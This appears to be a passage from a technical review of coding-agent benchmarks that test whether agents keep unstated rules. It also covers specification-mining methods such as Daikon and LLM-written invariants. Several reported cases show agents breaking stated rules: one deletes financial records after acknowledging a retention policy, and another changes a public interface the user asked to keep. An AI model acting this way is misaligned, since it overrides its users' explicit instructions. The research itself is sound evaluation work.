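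Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half the assertions when the task specified only the framework. When all the structural rules applied, their pass rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-5-mini in OpenHands had the smallest drop, from 65.8% to 52.2%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next in the same harness had the largest, from 73.0% to 27.6%.

Agents mostly obeyed the rules, even as the list got longer. Dente and colleagues scan the finished code for the required structure and give a run no credit if it breaks a rule, but scores fall by an average of 28 points even without that penalty. Among 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, they attribute only 1% to a broken rule and 71% to errors in the program's logic, such as a database query that returns the wrong rows. The study therefore measures how much following stated rules hurts an agent's ability to write working software,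 and all of those rules are generic conventions that many projects share.

Another 20 tasks are closer to everyday work. Dente and colleagues removed features from existing versions of the same blogging site and asked agents to restore them. The architecture and database were already in place, and the agent had to infer the conventions by reading the code. GPT-5.2 in OpenHands did best, completing 55.0% of the tasks in a single run of each. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the implicit rules from the difficulty of the features. The rules in these tasks still concern how the code is organized, not requirements specific to an application, such as keeping a paid invoice final.

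### Would more tests close the gap?

Thin test suites explain some of this gap, and benchmark designers could narrow it by writing more tests. Just running Navidrome's existing tests would have exposed the missing column. Yao and colleagues also cite an earlier manual audit, SWE-Bench+, in which one agent's score on SWE-bench fell from 12.47% to 3.97% once the auditors excluded patches that had passed because of weak tests or leaked solutions.

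Tests written in advance catch much less than tests written after someone has read the patch. In one DeepSWE task, a coding agent must add a new kind of cookie store to the web library HTTPX that works wherever the library accepts cookies. The official tests supply the store only when they create a client, and 42 attempts passed them. Yao and colleagues' auditing agent read the task and wrote nine more tests before seeing any attempt. Eleven attempts failed these tests, most of them when a test supplied the store for a single request. The auditing agent then examined three of the attempts that had passed and wrote four more tests, which another 13 attempts failed.

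The same pattern held on a larger scale. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens a benchmark's tests before any agent attempts the task, caught 9.9% of the faulty attempts that the full audit identified. The cheaper version of TestJack, which reads some of the attempts, caught 72.4%. Both figures rest on the assumption that the full audit is correct.

However many tests a suite has, it can expose a wrong patch only if at least one of them creates a situation in which that patch and a correct one behave differently. On a SWE-bench Pro task for the Open Library website, a function had to report how many of a reader's notes it couldn't move because they conflicted with existing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch reported one failure whenever there was a conflict, regardless of how many notes conflicted. It passed the official test, which created exactly one conflict. More tests with one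 conflict each wouldn't have exposed the error, but a single test with two would have. Similarly, no number of tests with a single company's invoices would expose the leaky export.

Each new test also needs an expected result. One way to get it is to run the reference solution alongside the patch being tested and report any difference, but some differences are harmless. When PatchDiff was used this way on SWE-bench patches, reviewers could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined, according to Yao and colleagues. Taking the expected result from the task description avoids this problem, but the test then can't check a rule that the description omits.

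New tests also have to reject bad code. In OmniCode, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a successful test for 43.8% of the C++ tasks when Sonwane and colleagues checked the test only against the correct fix, and for 25.0% when it also had to fail on every bad patch.

More tests can protect an unwritten rule only after somebody has identified the rule, found a situation in which code would break it, and confirmed that the test fails when that happens. The results of these tests also need a separate score, as in SWE-Gate, because a single pass rate doesn't distinguish a patch that fails to deliver the feature from one that delivers it by breaking the rule.

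## Benchmarks that score the unstated rule separately

Several benchmarks published in 2026 give each patch two scores, one for the requested change and one for a rule the change must follow. Whether the rule score measures how well a model handles unwritten rules depends on where the model could have found the rule.

### Two sets of tests and two reference patches

For the invoice export, such a benchmark would need four things:

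- A functional test, in which a company requests two of its three invoices and must receive exactly those two.
- A hidden invariant test, in which a second company requests the first company's invoice and must not receive its contents.
- A known-bad patch, which passes the functional test and fails the invariant test. The agent's leaky export would do.
- A good patch, which passes both. The export that uses `visible_invoices` would do.

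The two patches check the tests. If the invariant test doesn't save the first company's invoice, it can't fail, and the mistake shows up when the leaky patch passes. If the test requires an error message, the good patch fails, because it leaves out other companies' invoices without raising an error.

SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, already scores generic security rules separately from functionality. *SWE-Gate* (September 2026) does the same for rules that maintainers raised in code reviews. It has 303 bug-fixing tasks in 75 open-source Python repositories. In one task, a function that saves a table in the format of the statistics program Stata silently accepts a data type that the format doesn't support. The functional test checks that the repaired function raises an error. The rule is that the error message must name the unsupported type, so the rule test checks for "complex128"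 in the message.

A language-model agent builds each task by inserting a bug into working code and then writing the tests and both reference repairs. A task is valid only if the tests give the right results on four versions of the code.

| Version of the code | Functional test | Rule test | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repository | passes | no result required | A functional test that demands something the working code never did |
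| Original plus the bug | fails | no result required | A functional test that a patch can pass without fixing anything |
| Bug plus known-bad repair | passes | fails | A rule that every working repair obeys anyway, or a rule test that can't fail |
| Bug plus good repair | passes | passes | A rule that conflicts with the fix, or a rule test that no patch can pass |

A rule test might reject a correct repair that differs from the good one, as some SWE-bench tests do, and the table does not detect this fault. To catch it, a language model and then a person review each task and reject tests that enforce behaviour missing from the written rule.

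The other fault matters more for invariants. Because the rule test doesn't have to pass on the original repository, the table doesn't show that the rule held before the bug. An agent that fails the test may therefore have missed a new requirement rather than broken an existing rule. To measure preservation, an evaluator should also run the invariant tests on the code before the agent changes it. A test of a new export would have nothing to call yet, but tests of the existing invoice pages could run.

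### What happens when the agent knows the rule

The rules in *SWE-Gate* come from review comments on changes that the projects later merged. In one example, a contributor to Pydantic, a data validation library, added a feature by changing a public data format. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's code and suggested adding a parameter instead. A language model collects such requests, and fixed filters discard those about formatting, naming and documentation. From the rest, a language model keeps a rule only if a program can test it and a natural-looking fix could violate it.

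The benchmark uses three rates. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *N*<sub>F</sub> the number of patches that pass the functional test, and *N*<sub>F∩C</sub> the number that pass both tests:

- Functional success rate = *N*<sub>F</sub> / *N*
- Constraint following rate = *N*<sub>F∩C</sub> / *N*<sub>F</sub>
- Joint success rate = *N*<sub>F∩C</sub> / *N*

The joint rate is the product of the other two. Four models attempted every task twice in the same simple harness, once with the rule in the prompt and once without it. The hidden tests were the same both times.

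| Model | Functional success, rule omitted → given | Compliance among working patches | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

The published rates imply that 346 of 706 working patches (49.0%) broke the rule when it wasn't in the prompt. When it was, 221 of 644 (34.3%) still broke it. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model, breaches fell from 104 of 229 working patches to 67 of 227. Stating the rule removed only about a third of that model's breaches, so a lack of information can't explain the rest.

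The compliance rates are hard to compare directly because each condition has a different set of working patches. GPT-5.4-mini's compliance rose by 13.5 percentage points, but the number of patches that passed both tests rose only from 110 to 120, while the number of working patches fell from 217 to 187. Most of the increase therefore comes from the smaller denominator. The joint rate avoids this problem. Each model also had only one attempt per task in each condition, so chance could account for the smaller differences.

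Some rules were harder to follow than others. The three stronger models complied in 74% to 82% of working patches when the rule was to distinguish a missing value from an empty one, but in only 46% to 63% when the rule required a repair to cover more cases than the reported one. Tenant isolation is demanding in the same way because it has to hold on every path to the data, but no category in the benchmark covers tenants or permissions. About half the tasks involve error behaviour and nearly half involve data formats, metadata or types, with some overlap.

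### Whether the agent could have inferred the omitted rule

*SWE-Gate* gives the agent a repository and a bug report, then uses a hidden test to check a rule. When the agent isn't told the rule, this resembles a test of implicit invariants, except that the rule comes from a different repository. The benchmark transplants rules between similar projects, partly so that a model can't just recall the original fix.

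Programmers could infer some transplanted rules in almost any project. A competent programmer knows that changing a public data format can break other people's code, so the Pydantic rule would make sense in any library with users. Inferring the rule about naming the unsupported type depends more on the surrounding code. If the neighbouring error messages all name the type, a careful reader could infer that a new one should too. Otherwise, leaving it out may be reasonable.

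The designers reject a transplant if the new repository gives no natural reason for the rule, and a person inspects every remaining task. These checks show that the rule is plausible to someone who already knows it, but they don't test whether a reader who had never seen the rule would think of it.

The compliance rate isn't enough to answer the question either. A rate of 54.6% would result if half the rules were obvious and the other half impossible to guess, or if every rule were moderately difficult. Yao and colleagues count a requirement as inferable if at least half the models meet it without being told, and applying that test would take results for each rule. Even then, a model can comply without inferring anything. Many programmers put the offending value in an error message out of habit. And because the bug is in public code, a model that remembers the original lines can restore them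 and satisfy the rule by accident.

According to *Relic*, a benchmark may hide its tests but not its requirements. By that principle, the version with the rule in the prompt is fair, and the version without it is fair only for rules the agent can recover. *SWE-Gate* treats the version with the rule as the benchmark and the version without it as a comparison. The 54.6% is therefore best read as the share of GPT-5.5's working patches that happen to satisfy a reviewer's extra requirement. It helps estimate how much review such patches need, but it doesn't measure how well the model infers rules.

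*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes each rule from the project where it will be tested, which seems a natural solution. It links 495 issues from six projects to 1,787 design constraints found in the projects' own code reviews. Fewer than half of the resolved issues had patches that satisfied all the constraints. Whether a patch passed the tests had almost no relation to whether it respected the design. Giving agents the relevant constraints lowered the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points, and it stayed above 30%.

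An agent may be unable to find even a project's own rules. In one example, the web framework Django returned duplicate rows from a database. An early fix added a call to `distinct()` and passed every test, but was later reverted because it failed on PostgreSQL. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()`. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers had explained their choice in the pull request that finally fixed the problem, so an agent working from the code before that fix couldn't have read it. It might have found the reverted patch in the project history, or already known about PostgreSQL's behaviour.

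Yu and colleagues also use a language model to judge compliance, because different code can satisfy the same design constraint. This lets them cover rules that are hard to test, but they have no known-bad patch for each rule to confirm that the judge can recognize a violation.

### Rules in supplied documents

*Good Tech, Messy Spec* (Veit, 2026) puts the rules in writing, which avoids the doubt about whether a model could recover them. The benchmark, published in April, has 17 small JavaScript codebases, each with a security bug. The model receives the code, a description of the bug and two to four project documents, such as a security policy or an incident report. Visible tests check the bug fix, and three hidden checks per codebase cover rules that appear in the documents but not in the task.

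For each codebase, Veit wrote a bad candidate, a competent fix that ignores the documents, and confirmed that it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Veit also confirmed that a good candidate passes both sets of tests and that the starting code fails both. Because the starting code fails the hidden tests, the model has to add the rule rather than preserve it.

One of the codebases is a project-management service used by several companies. The reported bug is that a search returns every company's projects. The documents also contain rules for users within their own company. Developers may change only a project's status and may not delete projects. Project managers may also change a project's name and description, and only administrators may change its billing code. When a user requests another company's project, the service must return "Not found", not "Forbidden", to hide whether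 the project exists.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 each attempted the task four times. All eight patches fixed the leak between companies and answered "Not found", but none restricted which fields a user could change, so any member of a company could still edit its billing codes. The same design document contained both the error message rule and the field restriction. The models had evidently used the documents for part of the work, because when Veit removed them, Sonnet failed all three hidden checks, including those for the error message.

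Veit also gave this task to a junior developer, who did restrict the fields. The developer's code ignored a forbidden edit without returning an error, which protects the billing code just as well, but the hidden test counted this as a failure. The test was therefore stricter than the permission rule, and the bad and good candidates hadn't exposed the problem. An evaluator could have found it by writing a second good candidate that handles forbidden edits differently.

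Across the 17 tasks, Sonnet passed both the visible and hidden tests in 34 of 57 valid runs, and Opus did so in 43 of 52. Both models passed every run on seven of the tasks, so the multi-tenant result is the worst case, not a typical one.

#### Removing the documents

Veit reran 16 of the tasks on Sonnet without the documents to see whether it was using them or relying on what it already knew. Sonnet failed at least one hidden check on 15 of them. One task was to replace the login tokens of a web service. Sonnet still detected stolen tokens and applied the usual 90-day limit, which it could know from general practice, but it let access tokens last 60 minutes instead of the 5 minutes set in an incident report.

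No reader could infer the 5-minute figure from general knowledge, so a hidden test for it is fair only if the model receives the report. The experiment is good evidence that many of the rules depended on the documents, but it included only one run per task. On two tasks, Sonnet produced no valid code without the documents, so we can't tell which rules it would have followed.

#### Rules that oppose the visible goal

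Veit proposes that a rule is hardest to follow when it limits what the user asked for. In the clearest example, the task is to finish deleting a user's data. The documents require the program to keep financial records for seven years and to keep activity logs, with the user's identity removed from both. They also forbid deleting accounts under a legal hold. In all four runs, Sonnet mentioned the retention rules but still deleted the records. Opus kept them in two of three runs.

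The results support this hypothesis less than they first appear to. The legal hold conflicts most directly with deletion, yet every model respected it in every run. In the multi-tenant task, restricting fields extends the access-control fix beyond the reported bug rather than conflicting with it, and the models may have considered it outside the task. On another codebase, both models reconciled three conflicting documents about encryption without error. Perhaps models follow a plain prohibition more easily than a rule that requires doing only part of what was asked, such as keeping a record but removing the name. Testing either explanation would require pairs of tasks that share a rule and differ only in whether the request conflicts with it.

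The samples are also tiny. A model that succeeds half the time would still fail all four runs in a set of four one time in 16. The human comparison covers one person on three tasks. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 date from May 2025, and current models may do much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the deletion task in both its runs. Veit presents this as a smaller model beating a larger one, but Haiku 4.5 is also several months newer.

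Finally, the benchmark measures whether a model applies a documented rule it has been given. Each model received the documents in its prompt and returned its edits in a single reply, so unlike the usual coding agent, it didn't have to search for the rules and couldn't run tests and try again.

### Repairing 46 access-control flaws

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (October 2026) brings separate tests to large applications and current models. Its benchmark contains 46 published flaws from six web applications, including a medical-records system and a cloud storage platform. (It is called BAC-Bench, like the unrelated benchmark that Duarte and colleagues built to test ABSENTIA.)

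The study defines a successful repair with two conditions. Let *P*(*q*) be the decision that the owners intend for request *q*, *P*<sub>old</sub>(*q*) and *P*<sub>new</sub>(*q*) the decisions that the code makes before and after the patch, and *Q*<sub>d</sub> the requests that exploit the reported flaw. Then:

- Closure: *P*<sub>new</sub>(*q*) = deny for every *q* in *Q*<sub>d</sub>.
- Preservation: if *P*(*q*) = allow and *P*<sub>old</sub>(*q*) = allow, then *P*<sub>new</sub>(*q*) = allow.

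Each flaw has one program that tests closure and another that tests preservation, and both run against a live copy of the application. To test for a forbidden read, the closure program stores a long random marker in the victim's record, logs in as the attacker, repeats the attack and searches the response for the marker. To test for a forbidden write, it puts the marker in the attacker's request, then looks for it in the victim's database row and reads the record again through the victim's account.

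The preservation program uses the same methods to check that a legitimate user can still perform the affected operation. Both programs create the data they need and undo their changes afterwards, so one test can't alter the result of the next.

The unpatched application serves as the known-bad version. Before accepting a flaw into the benchmark, the researchers confirmed that the attack works on this version and that the preservation test passes. They didn't require the developers' official fix to pass both tests, and five of the 46 fixes failed at least one.

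One of those fixes was for a flaw in the medical-records system OpenEMR that let patients open other people's appointments. The fix searched for the requested appointment in a list of the patient's own appointments. If it was first in the list, the search returned its position, 0, which the code interpreted as "not found", so patients couldn't open their own first appointment. The error lasted almost two years. An evaluator who treated the official fix as the definition of correct behaviour would have marked a working patch as wrong.

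Claude Code with Opus 4.8 repaired 79.0% of the flaws on average over three runs, and Codex with GPT-5.5 repaired 76.8%. Eight models averaged 37.7% when they received only the files changed by the official fix and had to answer in a single reply. Many of their patches couldn't be applied because they were badly formatted. When the same models could correct the format and open other files, their average rose to 66.0%.

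Opening other files in the repository matters because they often define the rule. In one task, the model had to stop the wiki program XWiki from reactivating a disabled account. Kimi K2.7-Code wrote a check for a property called `disabled`, but XWiki uses a property called `active`, which is 0 for disabled accounts. The file that defines `active` was in the repository but not among the files the model received, so the model couldn't have recovered this detail in that run.

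Among the 2,735 patches that could be applied and built, the most common fault was a wrong or incomplete authorization policy, which affected 23.4%. Only 6.0% put the check in the wrong place. Policy errors were less frequent for Claude Code (14.3%) and Codex (11.4%), but were still the most common fault for both. A language model assigned these labels, which matched the majority verdict of three security researchers in 96.3% of the judgements checked.

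Of the 810 patches that failed a test, 169 stopped the attack but broke a legitimate operation. A benchmark that tested only the attack would have counted them as successes.

Some of the models' patches protected more operations than the official fix did. In the data-integration program Apache InLong, users could delete another group's data sources. The official fix added a permission check to the ordinary delete operation and two others, but not to `forceDelete`, which also deletes sources. Encouragingly, many of the models' patches protected `forceDelete` too, although the vulnerability report didn't mention it. The researchers confirmed that `forceDelete` was still vulnerable more than three years after that report, and InLong's maintainers fixed it in June 2026.

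However, every prompt described the access-control flaw and the steps of the attack, so the main rule was stated and the model had to work out only the details, such as which administrators are exempt. An agent asked to add a CSV export gets no such warning. Most of the flaws also became public around 2022, so the fixes may have been in the models' training data, although the generated patches almost never matched them exactly. The 79.0% therefore doesn't measure how often agents would preserve an access rule during other work.

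### Failing to find a rule and failing to apply it

An agent that leaks invoices may never have noticed that the other pages filter by company. It may have noticed but not realized that the rule also covers exports, or it may have tried to apply the rule and made a mistake. A hidden test gives the same result in all three cases.

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) measures only whether a model finds the constraints in a codebase. A program generates codebases of 27 to 30 Python files and plants 15 or 16 architectural constraints in each codebase. For example, one module may not import another directly, or data must pass through a validation step before it reaches a certain module. Every constraint leaves some evidence in a test, in the structure of the code or in a comment. The files have uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`, so the model has to read them.

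The model can take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three actions, it reports the dependencies and constraints it has found so far. Sapunov scores the constraints with *F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of reported constraints that are correct and *R* is the share of planted constraints that the model reported.

| Model | *F*<sub>1</sub> for constraints |
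|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.739 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.517 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.376 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.125 |

The experiment can also separate choosing the right files from understanding them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.517 when it chose its own files, 0.665 when it received the files that GPT-5.3-Codex had chosen, and 0.696 when it received the whole codebase, so much of its difficulty was in choosing files. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same whether it chose its own files or received the whole codebase, so its remaining errors came from interpreting the code or reporting what it had found.

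A low score may mean that a model understood a rule but described it in the wrong format. Every model scored zero with an earlier version of the prompt, which didn't explain how to fill in the fields that describe a constraint. Scores rose when Sapunov added definitions and worked examples, but they remain close to zero if the wording has to match exactly.

The worked examples also show the model what kinds of constraint to look for. A coding agent with an ordinary task doesn't get this guidance, so it might discover fewer rules than these scores suggest. Sapunov calls the results preliminary because they come from one run per model on each of three codebases, all built on the same architectural pattern. The framework includes tasks that require a model to use what it has learned, but the published experiment doesn't evaluate them.

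The other benchmarks provide evidence about whether agents apply rules they know. When *SWE-Gate* includes the rule in the prompt, every breach is a failure to apply the rule or to interpret it correctly. *ANCHOR* (2026), which covers constraints that accompany a coding task, describes the same kind of failure, in which a user explicitly asks for backward compatibility and the agent changes a public interface anyway. Veit's deletion task is another example, because Sonnet mentioned the retention rules before breaking them.

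An evaluator could separate the causes by testing the same rule in three ways, each in a fresh session:

1. Ask the agent which rules a new invoice page must follow.
2. Ask it to add the export, without mentioning the rule.
3. Ask it to add the export and state the rule in the request.

If the agent names tenant isolation in the first session and leaks data in the second, it can find the rule but doesn't apply it unprompted. If it also leaks data in the third, it can't reliably implement the rule. The sessions have to be separate because a question about rules can change how the agent works. In one of Sapunov's codebases, GPT-5.3-Codex opened four more modules when the interim questions were more detailed, apparently because the questions revealed gaps in its account.

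### Which rules the benchmarks cover

The table below classifies each benchmark by the kind of rule it tests and the easiest place for the model to find that rule. It includes RepoNormBench, the set of 121 tasks by He and colleagues that contains the Tiktoken example.

| Kind of rule | Stated in the task | In a project document | Only in code, tests or history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant isolation | Veit (the reported leak) | Veit (hiding whether a project exists) | none |
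| Authorization within an organization | *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* | Veit (field permissions) | none, apart from details of a stated rule |
| Legal state changes | none | Veit (no deletion during a legal hold) | none |
| Errors, data types and interfaces | *SWE-Gate*, rule given | none | He and colleagues; some of *SWE-Gate*, rule omitted |
| Architecture and design | none | none | Sapunov (finding only); some of Yu and colleagues |

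The first three entries in the last column describe the invoicing service. None of these benchmarks has a task in which an agent adds an ordinary feature to an application where the rules about who may see a record or when its status may change can be learned only from the existing code. The tasks about access also begin with a security bug, which directs the model's attention to the right part of the code in a way that a request for a CSV export does not.

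Transplanting rules can't easily fill this gap, because the evidence for a rule like tenant isolation is the many pages that follow it. A benchmark would have to use an application that already has those pages or generate them, as Sapunov does for architectural constraints. It would also need invariant tests that pass on the starting code, so that a failure shows the agent broke a rule the code already followed.

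The table has no column for unrecorded rules because none of the benchmarks covers them. Someone would have to disclose such a rule before anyone could write a hidden test for it. In Castle and Rubeck's method, an expert discloses the rule when rejecting a patch, and the team saves the rejected behaviour as a failing test, together with the reason.

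## Recovering unwritten rules from code and running programs

Someone has to identify an unwritten rule before an evaluator can test it, and developers may not think to mention rules they follow out of habit. Specification mining automatically infers such rules from source code, running programs or project history. Some of the candidate rules it produces are wrong, and the likely mistakes depend on the evidence used to infer the rules.

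### Rules about values: Daikon

Daikon runs a program, records the values of its variables and looks for conditions that held every time. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe how it works:

1. **Record.** Daikon saves values at the start and end of each function, including the arguments, the result and the fields of objects.
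2. **Fill in templates.** It has 75 templates, such as "*x* is constant", "*x* ≤ *y*" and "*x* is an element of *y*", and it applies them to the recorded variables.
3. **Discard what is false.** One contradicting execution is enough to eliminate a candidate.
4. **Discard likely coincidences.** Daikon calculates the probability that the pattern would appear by chance in random data. It reports the candidate only if this probability is below a threshold that the user sets.
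5. **Discard repetition.** It removes candidates that follow logically from others.

Suppose an evaluator of the invoicing service traces the function behind the invoice list while the existing tests run. The caller is `user`, and the invoices that the function returns are `returned`. If every test uses a single company, whose id is 1, Daikon can report:

```
user.tenant_id == 1
returned[].tenant_id elements == 1
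```

Both lines held in every recorded run, but only because of the particular test data. The real rule, that each returned invoice has the caller's `tenant_id`, also held in every run, but Daikon can drop it as redundant because it follows logically from those two lines.

The evaluator now adds a second company and traces requests from both. The new runs contradict both lines, and the real rule remains:

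```
returned[].tenant_id elements == user.tenant_id
```

A simplified version of the fourth step shows how much data this needs. Suppose the threshold is 1% and each returned invoice is equally likely to have come from either company. The probability that six invoices would all match the caller by chance is 1/2<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%, which is above the threshold. For seven invoices it is 0.8%, so seven are enough.

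This step doesn't protect against rules that hold only because all the test data comes from one company. A thousand more invoices from company 1 would only make "`tenant_id` equals 1" look more certain. The evaluator needs more varied data, and Daikon's mistakes can help show what is missing. In an example from Ernst and colleagues, Daikon reported that a stack never contains an empty reference, because the tests never added one, even though the stack allows them. Similarly, the evaluator can infer from "`tenant_id` equals 1" that no test includes a second company, which is the situation that exposes the leaky CSV export.

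A mined rule describes what happened in the recorded runs, but the code may not guarantee it. If both companies use the leaky export but request only their own invoices, Daikon will infer tenant isolation for the export too. That rule is correct, but the export can break it, so the evaluator still has to write a test that requests another company's invoice.

### Rules about order: mining automata

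Daikon's invariants describe the program at a particular point, such as the end of a function. Other rules govern the order of operations over time. Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications* (2002), infer such rules as automata, like the earlier one for invoice statuses. On the invoicing service, their method would start with a log like this:

```
create() returns 7
create() returns 8
send(7)
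void(8)
pay(7)
```

The miner first links calls that use the same value, which separates the history of invoice 7 from that of invoice 8. In the original system, an expert had to specify which arguments and results could be used to link calls. The miner then replaces each id with a standard name, *x*, so that invoices with the same history look identical. The two histories here become "create *x*, send *x*, pay *x*" and "create *x*, void *x*".

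Next, a learning algorithm arranges the histories in a tree and merges states that have similar continuations. For example, it may merge paid and void into one final state, because normally nothing follows either. Each transition has a weight that reflects how often it occurs in the histories. Finally, a program called the corer calculates how likely a history is to pass through each transition and removes the unlikely transitions.

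Suppose the log covers 1,000 invoices. Just before it ends, a faulty script turns three paid invoices back into drafts.

| Transition | Invoices that made it | Do the owners allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| draft to sent | 997 | yes |
| draft to void | 3 | yes |
| sent to paid | 933 | yes |
| sent to void | 64 | yes |
| paid to draft | 3 | no |

With a cutoff of 1%, the corer keeps the three common transitions and removes the other two. The resulting diagram correctly forbids reopening a paid invoice but also forbids voiding a draft. A hidden test based on this diagram would reject a correct patch that lets users void drafts. A cutoff of 0.1% would keep both rare transitions and allow paid invoices to become drafts again. No cutoff can keep one and remove the other, because they are equally rare.

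Ammons and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They compared the corer's likelihoods with the judgement of an expert who hadn't seen them. The expert kept states with likelihoods of 5%, 6% and 9% but discarded others at 13% and 20%, so no single cutoff could reproduce the expert's choices.

The miner can't avoid the problem by keeping every transition in the log. If the log contained no voided drafts, it wouldn't show whether the owners forbid voiding a draft or nobody had needed to. More generally, E Mark Gold proved that no method can learn every regular language (a set of sequences that a finite automaton can describe) from correct examples alone, because any finite collection of examples also fits a narrower rule that allows only those examples. Ammons and colleagues therefore use frequency as extra evidence, which is why a legal but rare transition can disappear.

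### Code that differs from similar code

Both methods depend on which parts of the program somebody runs. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) analyzes the source code instead, including paths that no test reaches. It treats the code as evidence of what its programmers believed.

Sometimes one function contains a contradiction. Suppose a handler reads `invoice.total` and on the next line checks whether `invoice` exists. The first line can crash if the invoice can be missing, and the check is pointless if it can't. The programmer has made a mistake either way, and a tool can report it without knowing whether the invoice can be missing.

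Tenant isolation needs a statistical version of this idea, because a handler that calls the tenant filter may do so by coincidence. The tool starts with a template, such as "Does security check *Y* protect *X*?", and fills the gaps with operations from the code. Here *X* is a query for invoices and *Y* is the tenant filter, `visible_invoices`. The tool counts how often *X* occurs and how often *Y* protects it, then calculates

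*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of cases, *e* is the number that follow the rule and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the expected share. Engler and colleagues typically set *p*<sub>0</sub> to 0.9. The result is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds 90%.

Suppose the invoicing service has grown to 48 handlers that read invoices, and 46 of them use the tenant filter. Then *e*/*n* is 0.958, and

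*z* = (0.958 − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1/48) = 0.0583/0.0433 ≈ 1.35.

This is fairly weak evidence. If each handler independently had a 90% chance of using the filter, there would be about a 13% chance that at least 46 of the 48 used it. The same proportion in a service with 480 handlers would give a *z* of about 4.3, because *z* increases with sample size.

At first, Engler and colleagues accepted every rule whose *z* exceeded a threshold and reported all its violations. A low threshold produced too many false alarms, and a high one left nothing interesting. They then ranked individual violations instead, so that a reviewer could start at the top and stop when false alarms became too common. With this ranking, a *z* of 1.35 is useful if it places the two exceptions high enough for a reviewer to read them, even if it doesn't prove the rule.

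#### Bugs and legitimate exceptions

Suppose one of the two exceptions is the leaky CSV export, which the team has merged, and the other is an admin page where support staff look up any customer's invoices. Both have the same *z*, because it describes the rule, not the handler. The reviewer has to read the code to find the difference. The admin page checks that the user is on the support staff, while the export is open to every customer.

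The reviewer can now narrow the rule to handlers that customers can use. Of these, 46 out of 47 follow it, *z* rises to about 1.80, and the export is the only exception. Narrowing the rule again to exclude exports would give 46 out of 46 and hide the leak. Excluding a handler therefore needs a justification other than that it breaks the rule. The staff check justifies excluding the admin page, but nothing similar justifies excluding the export.

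The count can also exaggerate the evidence. Suppose 30 of the 46 handlers inherit the filter from a shared class. Those 30 reflect one programmer's decision, so it's reasonable to count them as one case. Then 17 of 19 independent cases have the filter, and *z* falls to −0.08.

The approach worked well on operating systems, which contain many examples of each rule. Engler and colleagues found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD, and many of their reports led to corrections. Their tools inferred all the rules the researchers had previously written by hand, plus ten to a hundred times as many new ones. A young application with four invoice pages offers much less evidence for each rule.

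### Rules written by a language model

The methods described so far depend on templates or on counting operations. A language model can write a candidate rule as ordinary code and also use comments and variable names as evidence. The audit system ABSENTIA, for instance, uses this approach to infer what each route of a web application should guarantee.

*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) combines such guesses with Daikon's method of discarding any candidate that an execution contradicts. GPT-4o reads a class, a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it, and writes conditions that should hold before and after every public operation. It also writes tests that call those operations in many combinations. The tests don't need expected results because they are used only to rule out false conditions. If a condition fails, the model receives the error message and has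 up to three attempts to repair it.

On nine standard C++ data structures, GPT-4o produced about 25 candidate invariants per structure, and 77% of them passed a separate set of unit tests. After the filtering and one round of repair, all the remaining candidates passed. Sun and colleagues also made small random changes to the code. The unit tests failed to detect 1,057 of these changes, and the generated invariants caught 118 of those (11.2%).

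They ran Daikon on the same structures and found that seven of its 47 invariants were wrong. One stated that a queue's maximum size is always 10, and another that a vector's contents are always in increasing order. These false invariants also held in the unit tests, because both sets of tests had built their data in similar ways. A second test suite is therefore weak evidence for a mined rule if it builds its data much as the first did.

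GPT-4o probably knew what a queue or a balanced tree should do before it read the code, so standard data structures are an easy case. A more realistic trial used a 1,635-line class from Z3, a widely used program for solving logical constraints. One of Z3's authors reviewed the 56 generated invariants:

- 11 distinct invariants were correct and useful. They included the two that the developers had written themselves, which the model hadn't seen.
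- 5 were correct but of limited use.
- 16 were correct but useless, such as a statement that a true-or-false value is either true or false.
- 2 were wrong.
- The remaining 22 repeated others.

The reviewer therefore had to read about five candidates for each useful one. The method also covers only part of what the invoicing service needs. A condition on a single invoice can express "a paid invoice has payments equal to its total", but not tenant isolation, which also depends on who is making the request.

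#### Correct rules that are too loose

A rule can be true of the program and still permit serious mistakes. For example, "The export returns only rows from the invoice table" is true of both the leaky export and the correct one. An evaluator therefore has to check that a rule excludes incorrect behaviour as well as allowing correct behaviour.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both. For each of 164 short programming exercises, a model receives the description and a correct solution and writes a specification in the formal language Rocq. A second model then tries to prove that the specification accepts hundreds of correct outputs, and Rocq checks the proofs. The specification fails if the second model can't prove this, or if it proves that the specification accepts any of ten wrong outputs.

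| Model that wrote the specifications | Valid Rocq code | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
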